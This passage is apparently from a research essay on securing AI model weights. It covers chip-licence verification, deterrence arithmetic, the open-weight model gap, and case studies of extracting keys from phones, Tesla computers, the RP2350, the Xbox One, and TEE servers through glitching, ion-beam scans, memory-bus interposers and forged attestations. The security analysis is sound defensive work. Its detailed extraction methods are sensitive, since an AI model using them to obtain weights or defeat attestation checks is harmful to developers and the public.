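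This explains two apparently conflicting standards for the same technology. The August 2024 memo that set out the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, requires "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attack permanently disables the device, because penalties may be worthless once a violation has led to a catastrophe. Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard, under which a system is secure enough if circumventing it costs more than it brings in for most actors in most circumstances.

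They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations harder. It is a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after signing. The underlying argument is stronger, because an agreement on training can survive a few rogue chips, and a country that would have to modify 50,000 chips may decide it isn't worth the effort.

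Stopping "most actors" is not enough to protect weights, because one exceptional actor can take everything. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that compromising a single device could be enough to leak a valuable model. The memo's requirement is closer to what weights need, but it was also written with rule-breaking in mind. It allows for attacks that destroy the chip, since a destroyed chip cannot train anything. But a thief who has read the decryption key no longer needs a working chip, so a device that protects weights must erase its secrets before anyone can read them.

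### How much does it cost to edit a chip?

Whether chip licences are secure enough depends on what it costs to defeat the check on each chip. Commenters in an online discussion, *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, disagreed widely about that cost.

One commenter estimated that altering a chip's circuits would probably cost less than $1,000. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which can cut and add connections inside a chip. According to the commenter, university laboratories rent out the machines for $100 to $350 an hour, a single edit takes less than an hour, and preparing one chip takes about a day.

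Another commenter expected the task to be completely infeasible for more than 10,000 chips. An accelerator has over 80 billion transistors, so its designer could scatter many copies of the checking circuit across it. The attacker would have to reach connections several layers deep, all over the chip, without damaging the layers above. Each edited chip would then have to run for weeks in a data centre. The commenter argued from general principle and claimed no specific knowledge of the technique.

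The answer depends mostly on how many edits each chip needs, so these estimates conflict less than they seem to. If one edit disables the check, 10,000 chips require at most 10,000 hours of machine time. Ten machines running continuously could finish in about six weeks. At $1,000 a chip, the whole job would cost $10 million, which a state could easily afford.

Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie that could put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each checking the licence independently. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If every block needed its own one-hour edit, editing one chip would take 10,000 machine hours and cost at least $1 million, and editing 10,000 chips would cost at least $10 billion. This is an upper estimate of the protection, because an attacker would look for something that all the blocks depend on, such as a shared source of randomness or a flaw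 in the licence check.

The low estimate has weaknesses too. Its preparation time is based on research on reading the memory of a small Raspberry Pi controller. That chip is much simpler than an H100, and the research did not involve changing any circuits. When challenged on this, the commenter suggested working from the back of the chip, where almost no wires or protective layers are currently in the way. Chipmakers may start routing power through the back within a few years, which would make this harder. Nobody in the discussion pointed to a successful edit of a modern accelerator.

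Ansari agrees with the sceptics about scale, and calls it economically implausible for even highly capable states to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This seems right for a chip with many independent checks, but is much less certain for one with a single weak point.

Someone who wants the weights can avoid this problem by reading out the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. The commenter with the low estimate called circuit editing the most advanced attack of this kind and thought reading out the key would be simpler. With the key, a thief could pose as a genuine device and ask the developer to release the weights. Even if extracting the key cost $1 million and ruined the chip, the thief would have to succeed only once.

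### Detection and deterrence

States that sign a treaty on AI chips normally want to hide any violation. This makes them easier to deter than an attacker who does not mind being seen. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking such treaties, borrows a model of "covert adversaries" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In this model, a party refrains from cheating if

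chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

According to the draft, covert cheating reverses the attacker's usual advantage, because an inspector has to catch only one violation. If inspections have a 2% chance of exposing a secret training programme in any week, the chance of exposing it within a year is 65%. At the same weekly rate, a spy who needs one week to steal the weights has a 2% chance of being caught.

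Random inspection is also less likely to catch someone who tampers with only a few devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand newly made devices. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. If they had altered only one, the chance of testing it would be 0.1%. To raise that to 63%, inspectors would need to test 63% of all the devices made.

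One missing accelerator is also easy to explain away, though a thousand would not be. Petrie and Aarne mention that a company might report a few devices as lost, and hardware failures are common enough to make this believable. They cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. According to the working draft, deterrence weakens when a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction.

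What happens after detection matters even more. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run, other states can demand that it stop, and the cheating state loses the rest of its expected gain. A thief caught after copying the weights still has the file, so the expected penalty has to outweigh the full value of the theft. If the theft is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

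That could deter a customer with assets in the developer's country, but it is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, which already expects accusations of spying. It also does nothing about people who receive the weights later, since they may never have signed anything.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI treaties should follow the model of nuclear inspections, where tampering need not be impossible but must leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This standard is sensible for a treaty, but evidence of tampering helps protect weights only if someone finds it before the copy leaves the building, or if the threat of punishment deters the attempt.

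### When can a developer rely on cost for weights?

None of this means that every model needs complete prevention. The billion-dollar prize in the example was an assumption, and for many models it is far too high. A rough estimate of the prize is

*V* = *u* × *g* × *m*

Here *g* is how much more the stolen model is worth per month than the best model the thief could obtain legally, *m* is the number of months this advantage lasts after the theft, and *u* is the chance that the thief can use or sell the copy. A developer can rely on the cost per device if *V* is less than *c* for every likely thief. Adding *D* to *c* would make this test easier to pass, but someone else may already have paid *D*.

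The simplest case is a model that is worth less than it costs to extract once. Suppose a small translation model in a phone would save a rival $5,000 a month for six months. The rival gains at most $30,000, so a *c* of $50,000 is enough. The developer would need to measure whether extraction from a real phone costs anything like $50,000. The developer should also consider the thief who values the model most, not the average one. Hobbyists are hard to account for because they may spend hundreds of hours extracting a model they have no commercial use for and then publish it.

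A close substitute lowers *g*, sometimes to almost nothing. A thief gains very little from stealing a model that cost $100 million to train if a free model does the same work equally well. But the substitute has to be good at the task the thief cares about, and the best closed models still have no close substitute for some valuable tasks. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent closed models, even though open ones have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

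If the advantage fades quickly, *m* is small, and a slow attack can take up most of that time. An extraction that takes four months is pointless if a free model matches the stolen one within three. But the developer must measure *m* from the earliest date the weights could be stolen. A thief who steals them before release may keep the advantage for much longer than one would estimate from the public record, and a thief who has already perfected the attack on the previous model may need only days to extract the new weights.

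Storing something different on each device also helps, because the thief, like the pirate, then has to break many devices to get everything. This protects personal data or small additions that adapt a model to one customer, but not a base model that all the devices share. A developer could instead split the weights so that no single accelerator holds all of them. The cost of theft then becomes *D* + *k* × *c* for *k* pieces. With 72 pieces and the original figures, this comes to $8.6 million, still less than 1% of the prize. Splitting multiplies only *c*, the smaller of the two costs, and a shared flaw may let the thief collect all the pieces at once.

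The last possibility is that the thief can't use or spread the copy, which makes *u* small. A company that suddenly offered a competitor's model would risk a lawsuit, and a very large model needs expensive hardware. But the thief could sell the copy to someone in another country who can run it, or post it on the internet. A small *u* is believable only if the developer can explain why nobody who might receive the copy would have any use for it. Such an explanation is plausible for software tied to one manufacturer's machines, but much less so for a general-purpose model that runs on rented accelerators.

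### How quickly do free models catch up?

The usual argument for relaxing security on frontier models is that free substitutes arrive so soon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the most recent estimate of the delay. It takes the score of the best model with downloadable weights and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

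Even a three-month advantage would make the theft profitable. If a frontier model were worth $20 million a month more to a thief than the best free one, that advantage would be worth $60 million, while the theft in the example would cost $5.05 million. A *c* of $50,000 would be enough only if the advantage were worth less than about $17,000 a month.

The gap also changes from day to day. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it grew by a day for every day that passed without a better open model. To estimate how long stolen weights would keep their advantage, a developer has to guess when the next better open model will arrive.

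Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. If so, the closed model would be further ahead on a thief's real tasks than the public scores suggest. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the open model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

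Raschka adds that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An intruder in a developer's data centre could steal a private model instead of the one the public already uses.

The gap is also a poor guide to the danger of misuse, which depends on a model's ability in a few hazardous fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap for hacking than the three months on Raschka's general index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026 and thinks it has broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public about five months after the Anthropic model appeared.

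AISI regards this delay as advance notice. While only companies with closed models have a capability, they can refuse dangerous requests and block users, and everyone else has some time to prepare. A theft could end the delay on its first day.

*V* measures only what the thief gains, and the harm to other people may be far larger. A criminal group might value a model at $100,000 and cause $1 billion of damage with it. Making the theft cost $200,000 would deter that group, but not a slightly richer one or an extremist who does not care about profit. The developer of a dangerous model has to base its protection on the possible harm, even when a stolen copy has little commercial value.

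A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models have appeared, even though its commercial advantage has faded. But if a free model without safeguards has the same ability, stealing the closed one adds little to the danger.

This could make complete prevention easier, because it might have to last only until then. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, shortening the protection from five years to three months would raise the permitted yearly risk per server from two in a million to 40 in a million. But the developer would be relying on a forecast. If companies stopped publishing their best weights, or removed the dangerous abilities before publishing them, the protection would have to last much longer than planned.

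## What does it cost to extract a model from a phone, car or other device sold to the public?

For devices they sell to the public, developers usually aim for a high cost per device. Researchers have attacked phone apps, cars, microcontrollers and games consoles and published much of what the attacks required, which shows how high that cost is. Most of them were after keys or software rather than weights, but their results still matter for weights because a thief often needs only a key to get them.

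### Models in phone apps

An app that runs a model on the phone usually contains the model, so anyone can download the app, unpack it with free software and look for the file. Xu and colleagues did this in 2019 for 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models, according to *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on stealing models from devices. Developers had obfuscated (disguised the contents of) 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, so at least two in five had neither protection.

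A larger study, ModelXray, later covered apps from three stores and found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. One model appeared in more than 80 apps. When a company licenses a model this widely, a thief can take the file from whichever app protects it worst.

Encryption stops someone who only unpacks the app. But the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, so the owner can search the phone's memory for it, again with free tools. Running the model in a TEE prevents this search. The attacker then has to use distillation or measure side channels, which are by-products of the computation such as power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions.

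These last methods are hard to put into practice, even after they are published. Nayan and colleagues list 25 attacks from the research literature and report which ones they could reproduce. They succeeded with three of the four that take a model from the app's files or the phone's memory, but with only two of the 14 that rely on side channels or on data moving inside the device. One of those two recovers only the model's architecture, and the other copies what the model does without recovering every weight. Eleven of the remaining twelve had no public code to try, so the results don't show that those attacks fail, but they do suggest that an ordinary owner will only be able to take a model from the app's files or the phone's memory.

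### Tesla's driving computer

The computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot is much better protected than a typical app. A separate security processor on Tesla's own chip checks the signature on every piece of software at startup. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin wanted to bypass it to read crash data and study the system.

According to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*, the three doctoral students bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer. Notebookcheck's *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students* reports that their tools cost €600. They used voltage glitching, which means briefly interrupting a chip's power to cause an error, such as accepting software it should reject. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that tuning the equipment took several months.

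The attack gave the researchers full administrator rights. According to the abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), they extracted program code, users' data including video from the car's cameras, and the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla. Some of the data remained inaccessible because it was encrypted. Keysight, which sells test equipment, considers the method basic and thinks any professional hardware laboratory could easily repeat the result.

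That board was Tesla's Hardware 3. Part of the same team then attacked its successor, Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report 292 successes in 60,083 attempts. At 33 attempts a second, the run lasted half an hour and a glitch succeeded about every six seconds. They measured this on only one chip and first had to remove components from the board, but they found no new defences against the attack they had already used on Hardware 3.

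Tesla protects the weights separately. The car downloads them encrypted, and its computer decrypts them inside secure memory on the AI processor. The decrypted weights never leave that memory, so an owner with administrator rights can't extract them just by searching the main memory, as they could on a phone.

The weak point is the key that encrypts the weights. Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the secrets an attacker can extract, because another processor on the chip holds it in readable form for a time. They do not report decrypting any weights, but someone with the key and the encrypted download could presumably do so on an ordinary computer, without reading the secure memory.

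The chip's root key and some other built-in keys appeared to be safe. The researchers recommend using, wherever possible, dedicated key slots that let the hardware use a key without revealing it to software. This would be a modest change, so the attack is better evidence of how this computer handles one key than of the limits of protection in cars.

Older Tesla computers show how a difficult physical attack can lead to an easy one. Autopilot 2 and 2.5 use NVIDIA's Tegra X2 chip, as do some augmented-reality headsets, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (2025). The speaker used fault injection, which forces a chip into errors, to copy the chip's startup code from a developer's kit. That code contained a flaw that an attacker can exploit over USB. The USB attack also works on Tesla's hardware, according to a conference listing from Calendify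 (2025). The researcher needed the laboratory equipment only once, so the cost model counts the fault injection as part of the discovery cost. The per-device cost fell to roughly that of a cable and some software.

### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a microcontroller with defences against fault injection. Its detectors halt the chip when a voltage glitch occurs, and a second circuit repeats important checks. Raspberry Pi stored a 128-bit secret in the chip's permanent memory, locked it, and offered $10,000 to the first person who could read it.

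Nobody claimed the prize within the first month. Raspberry Pi doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each, according to its *Security through transparency*. All four needed physical access. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

Two of the winners glitched the chip's power supply, and another used a laser. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which disturb such a small area that the glitch detectors can miss them. One winner described the work as a multi-month project with many dead ends. The laser attack was probably the most worrying for other chipmakers, since many of them treat lasers as a tool for expensive laboratories. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says home-built laser equipment now costs less than €1,000. Raspberry Pi admitted it had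 overestimated the cost and complexity of such attacks.

The remaining winner, a team from the security company IOActive, read the memory directly. They stripped the chip down to the layer that stores the data and scanned it with a focused ion beam, which showed programmed and unprogrammed cells at different brightness. The process destroys the chip and costs "a few k$" in machine time, according to Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*.

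The method shows cells in pairs and reveals only whether at least one cell in each pair holds a 1. If both cells in every pair hold random bits of the same 128-bit key, about 76 bits of uncertainty remain on average, which is too much for most attackers to search through. The team's first attempt to read the two cells separately failed, though they expect that further work could succeed. Storing each bit next to its opposite would hide everything from the current method, because every pair would look the same.

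Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in their joint account, *Security through Transparency*, that later versions of the chip include fixes for the other four attacks, but they list none for the ion-beam method. Zonenberg and colleagues think the physical effect behind that method is impossible to prevent. They suggest encrypting the stored data, or spreading a key over so many cells that reading it takes far more work. They also conclude that attackers "can and will" extract any secret in on-chip memory, but they tested only one kind of memory in one chip, which is not enough to prove that.

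Some of the chip's defences have lasted longer. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi started a second challenge, to defeat the chip's protected encryption software by measuring side channels. Almost six months later nobody had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, and the company removed one layer of protection to make the task easier. This is encouraging, but the chip also looked safe for the first month of the earlier challenge, before someone found a way in. A prize of this size attracts skilled hobbyists and small companies, so the result is little evidence of what a state could do.

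### The Xbox One and the price of ten games

Few consumer devices have had to resist attacks by their owners for as long as Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013. A glitching attack had defeated the security of its predecessor, the Xbox 360. Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and recover the loss through game sales, so piracy threatens the whole business.

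3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk in which Tony Chen explained the design. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Few owners would spend more than that to avoid paying for games. This is the pirate's calculation from the cost model, with each broken console worth at most $600.

The designers assumed that the owner could touch every pin outside the main processor, so they distrusted the disk, the flash storage and even the main memory, and kept the important secrets inside the processor. They made each key available only during the startup stage that needed it. They did not try to stop someone willing to spend thousands of dollars on the tools chipmakers use to analyse silicon. According to 3mdeb, Chen also described a group that bought several consoles and scraped away a chip layer by layer to find where to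 drill. An attack like that cost far more than the $600 they were planning for.

Microsoft also made most of the software replaceable. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that each layer has its own protection and that the keys change between versions, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. The exception is the boot ROM, the small program that runs first. It is part of the silicon, so Microsoft cannot change it after the console leaves the factory.

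In 2024, an exploit called Collateral Damage gave owners control of the virtual machine in which apps run but did not allow piracy, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that by August Microsoft had fixed the flaw and removed the app involved from its store. The replaceable layers were meant to allow for partial breaks like this one.

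The boot ROM was not broken until 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls it the first compromise at that level in roughly 12 years. Bliss needs two precisely timed voltage glitches in the same startup. Each works about 1% of the time, so both succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took millions more attempts. Gaasedelen also had to build his own measuring equipment, because Microsoft had disabled the usual ways of seeing what the chip was doing.

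With Bliss, an owner can run any software on the console and decrypt its firmware and games, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Microsoft cannot fix the vulnerability on existing machines. However, the attack applies only to early Xbox One hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use. TechSpot mentions speculation about a possible modchip, a small add-on circuit that would perform the glitches automatically.

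If a modchip sold for less than $600, the Xbox One's design would fail by its own standard. But by then the console would be at least 12 years old, and Microsoft has already replaced it with newer models. The Xbox One is good evidence that a company can keep the cost of piracy high for the commercial life of a product, even when the owner has the device at home.

### Why a console can survive a break

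Most of these attacks are much cheaper to repeat than to invent:

| Target | First success | Repeating it on another device |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model in a phone app | Free software | Unnecessary, as every copy of the app contains the same file |
| Tesla Hardware 3 and 4 | About €600 of tools and several months, for Hardware 3 | Work on one board, then perhaps minutes of attempts |
| RP2350, fault injection | Up to several months of research | The same equipment, unless a newer version fixes the flaw |
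| RP2350, ion beam | Mapping the memory, plus a few thousand dollars of machine time | More machine time and another destroyed chip |
| Xbox One | Custom tools and millions of attempts | Roughly 10,000 attempts for each success |

Making 10,000 attempts may not be much work. If each took five seconds, they would take about 14 hours, and a machine could make them unattended. Finding the settings requires millions of attempts, and each million would take two months at the same speed. These devices therefore resemble card A in the earlier comparison of smartcards, which was very hard to break the first time and fairly easy afterwards.

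A console maker can tolerate this because a stolen game is not much use by itself. The game is the same on every disc, just as the weights are the same on every device, so a pirate needs to decrypt it only once. But an unmodified Xbox One will not run a game without a valid signature. Each customer for the pirated copy therefore has to break a console too, or pay someone to do it, which repeats the per-device cost.

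Model weights have no such second barrier, since any accelerator with enough memory will run them. Old games could lose their barrier too. TechSpot points out that Bliss lets researchers study the console closely enough to build an accurate software emulator, which could run decrypted games on an ordinary computer.

The console maker can also limit the damage after a break by issuing an update, changing the keys for future games and putting a better chip in the next version. Future games make up much of the value it wants to protect. A model developer can do the same for its next model, but weights that have already leaked keep working.

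The Xbox One went twelve years without a publicly known break, which is longer than almost any AI model would need protection. This doesn't prove that a device can prevent theft for as long as necessary, because the public record leaves out secret attacks, as it does for thefts of weights. The console was also eventually broken, even though its designers had specifically prepared for glitching.

### Weights that work on only one chip

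Developers have tried to give models a barrier like the console's by making the weights useless on other hardware. They usually rely on a physically unclonable function, which Nayan and colleagues include among the hardware defences for models. Tiny manufacturing differences make every chip behave slightly differently, even from others of the same design. The chip can measure these differences each time it starts and turn them into a number that identifies it.

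In a simple version, the chip uses its fingerprint to generate a long list of random-looking numbers, one for each weight. Let *w* be a weight and *rᵢ* the matching number on device *i*. The device stores

*sᵢ* = *w* + *rᵢ*

with the sum wrapping round at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock. Before multiplying, the chip subtracts *rᵢ* and gets *w* back. Someone who copies the stored file to a different chip gets nonsense, because that chip subtracts the wrong numbers.

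If the numbers are unpredictable and differ on every device, the stored files reveal nothing about the weights, even to someone who collects a thousand of them. But *w* is the same on every device, so a thief who learns the fingerprint of just one can calculate the original weights and run them on any machine. The thief could also read *w* directly after the chip subtracts *rᵢ*.

This kind of binding is therefore useful against a customer who pays for one licence and copies the file to a hundred machines. It does much less against extraction, where it amounts to encryption with an unusual key. The chip need not store that key while the power is off, so an ion-beam scan like IOActive's, which reads stored data from an unpowered chip, should find nothing useful. The binding would probably not have helped Tesla, whose weight encryption key was exposed while the computer was handling it.

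Designers sometimes consider scrambling only a small part of the model, because unscrambling every weight takes time and energy. A thief could then copy the rest and try to retrain the missing part, which may cost far less than training the whole model. How well the retraining works depends on which weights the designer scrambled and how much suitable data the thief has.

### Weights built into the wiring

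Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, proposes a more radical approach that eliminates the weight file by building each weight into a chip's permanent circuitry. An ordinary processor has a general multiplier that accepts any weight, but each multiplier in Li's design handles one fixed number, so the chip needs no memory for weights and uses much less energy. The drawback is that updating the model requires replacing the chip.

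Li estimates that a model with 1.1 billion parameters would fit on a single chip of 520 square millimetres, and that a model with 7 billion would need eight smaller chips. Both are small by current standards, about the size a phone or laptop can run.

The design would stop the cheap attacks described above. The chip has no file to unpack or decryption key to steal, and glitching the startup checks would not reveal its wiring. Li therefore expects a thief to take the chip apart, photograph it layer by layer and reconstruct the circuit. According to the paper, this raises the cost of extraction from $2,000 to more than $50,000.

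The $50,000 figure is an estimate. Li has not made such a chip, and nobody has tried to extract a model from one. Li tried the idea with a tiny network on a reprogrammable chip, but the hardwired version needed more than three times the available capacity and never ran there. A test with a single artificial neuron confirmed that fixed multipliers take up less space.

Li's other figures suggest that physical extraction could cost much more. Li estimates that the equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, and that the work takes three to six months. At those rates, $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days. Renting the laboratory every day for three months would cost about $450,000, even at the lower rate. The $50,000 figure could still be right if most of the time went into analysing the images on ordinary computers, which doesn't require a laboratory.

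Side channels could make extraction cheaper. A hardwired weight never changes, so the chip produces the same pattern of power use every time it performs the same calculation. An attacker can repeat the measurement millions of times and average out the noise. Li lists an oscilloscope at $50,000 and probes at $20,000, but an attacker could rent these or use them for other work. The method is well established for cryptographic keys of 128 or 256 bits, but the attacker would have to recover billions of weights. Li acknowledges that this would require new techniques and that a capable attacker might get below the $50,000 barrier.

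The amount of data also makes a physical attack harder. The smaller model contains 4.4 billion bits, compared with the 128 that IOActive was looking for, and the chip has almost 95 times the area of an RP2350. But a neural network can usually tolerate some errors in its weights, whereas a single wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. A thief could therefore accept an imperfect copy and correct some of the errors with further training.

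One successful extraction would almost certainly yield a copy that runs on other hardware. The circuits represent ordinary numbers, and Li's examples use a standard architecture that common software supports, so a thief who wrote the numbers to a file could run the model on a normal accelerator. The copy would lack some detail from the original model, because the design rounds the weights to 4 bits and removes the smallest ones. But it would match the model on the chip, which is good enough for the product's customers.

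Li argues that the barrier is a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends extra protection for frontier models. But by the test in the previous section, a model worth $500,000 to a rival is still worth stealing for $50,000. Li suggests using the design for products that change every one or two years. If extraction took three to six months after release, the thief would still have 6 to 21 months before the next version.

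All chips of the same design would have identical wiring, so a thief would need to extract the weights from only one. The developer could not fix a weakness in chips it had already sold. It would also have to send the weights to the factory as part of the chip's design. An employee there who copied the design files could recover the weights without buying a chip or renting an ion beam.

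## Can one compromised server expose weights that were delivered encrypted?

Servers run much larger and more valuable models than phones or cars, so a $50,000 barrier to theft is rarely enough. Developers who have to put such a model on a server they do not fully control usually rely on key release, in which only a machine that passes attestation receives the decryption key. Key release is one use of confidential computing, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked fourth in importance for AI security.

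In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a valuable model on their own infrastructure (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### From encrypted file to running model

The middle steps below follow OPAQUE's standard, and other key-release systems work in much the same way.

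| Step | What happens | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery | The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the server | The cipher, and the key service that holds the decryption key |
| 2. Challenge | The protected program asks the key service for a random number that works only once | The key service never repeats a number, so nobody can reuse an old attestation |
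| 3. Attestation | The processor, and the accelerators if required, sign statements containing the number, a fingerprint of the software and a new public key | The signing keys are still secret, the manufacturers are honest, and the fingerprint covers all the software that matters |
| 4. Check | The key service verifies the signatures and certificates, looks for revoked keys and compares the fingerprint with the approved one | The list of revoked keys is current, and the approved software has no serious flaw |
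| 5. Release | The key service encrypts the decryption key with the new public key | Only the TEE holds the matching private key |
| 6. Decryption | The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads them into the accelerators | The hardware keeps everyone else out for as long as the model runs |

Step 3 involves at least two manufacturers. Intel describes a combined check in which its service collects separate evidence from the processor and the accelerator, verifies the processor's evidence itself, and forwards the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the accelerator releases the session keys for its protected mode only after the whole chain passes verification.

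The fingerprint can also miss code that runs with access to protected memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of code in the tables that describe a server's hardware to its operating system. The essay reports that Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer has nothing to compare them with.

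The biggest weakness is that the key service relies on numbers and signatures sent over a network and never examines the machine itself. Only step 6 depends on whether the hardware can protect a secret, so someone with a stolen signing key can complete steps 2 to 5 on an ordinary computer.

A thief who has such a key and a copy of the encrypted file can request a challenge, create a new key pair, and sign a statement that their computer is a genuine TEE running the approved software. Every check in step 4 succeeds. The key service then sends the decryption key in a form the thief can open, and the thief decrypts the entire model without having touched a server that was running it. The thief still needs the file and permission to contact the key service, but a customer has both, and so might someone with a customer's login.

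If the key service accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, the model's safety depends on every such processor ever sold, including the ones a thief buys to practise on. *N*, the number of devices in the earlier risk formula, then includes all of them, even if the developer has only 1,000 servers.

### Reading a signing key from the memory bus

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They worked against Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and in some cases against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

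All of these TEEs encrypt main memory, but on servers the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel's earlier PC chips had stronger encryption. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel abandoned it to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

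The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer that makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker a second way to reach protected data. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that the attack breaks both SGX and SEV-SNP. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the interposer is cheap and evades the server's startup check for duplicate addresses.

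WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. According to the essay by the Ritual developer, WireTap took a signing key from an Intel server with older DDR4 memory in under 45 minutes, using less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers then used a forged attestation to join the test network of the Secret blockchain, which sent them its secret seed. TEE.fail, disclosed a month later, extended the attack to current DDR5 memory in about 15 minutes and at about the same cost.

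Chuang and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

The researchers recovered the key by watching the processor sign a statement. For each signature, the processor picks a secret random number *k* and multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by *k*. To save time, it first writes a table of small multiples of that point to memory. It then works through *k* a few bits at a time, reading the table entry that matches each group of bits.

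An eavesdropper sees only ciphertext, but can record what each entry looks like when the processor writes it and recognise it when the processor reads it back. If the processor used groups of four bits, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 readings would reveal a 256-bit *k*. In the standard signature method ECDSA, the private key *d* then follows from a single signature (*r*, *s*) and the hash *h* of the signed message:

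*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r* (mod *m*)

where *m* is a public constant of the curve. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to recover an Intel attestation key. The machine had every available update, and Intel's own service gave it the highest trust rating.

The attack requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. The interposer can observe only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 to run these TEEs, so the team altered the operating system to put the relevant data on the observed channel. The server's owner can easily do this, but a technician would need administrator rights or an accomplice who has them. A technician would normally also have to switch the server off to fit the interposer, and staff at a careful data centre might notice the interruption.

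With the stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign statements for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA-signed attestation from an accelerator in a different machine as if it came from their own. They then ran two applications, including an interface for a language model, without using that accelerator or any TEE protection.

Without needing forgery, the team also read a private key directly from one of the Secret network's protected programs. They used it to obtain the master key that all the network's nodes share. All the servers running an AI model share its weights in the same way.

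The results for AMD were more limited. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that an application was using inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature meant to hide ciphertext. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

### Attacks on AMD without an interposer

Two attacks from 2026 need only software. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the first, Fabricked, in April. It exploits how an AMD processor sets up memory routing during startup. A malicious cloud host can use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

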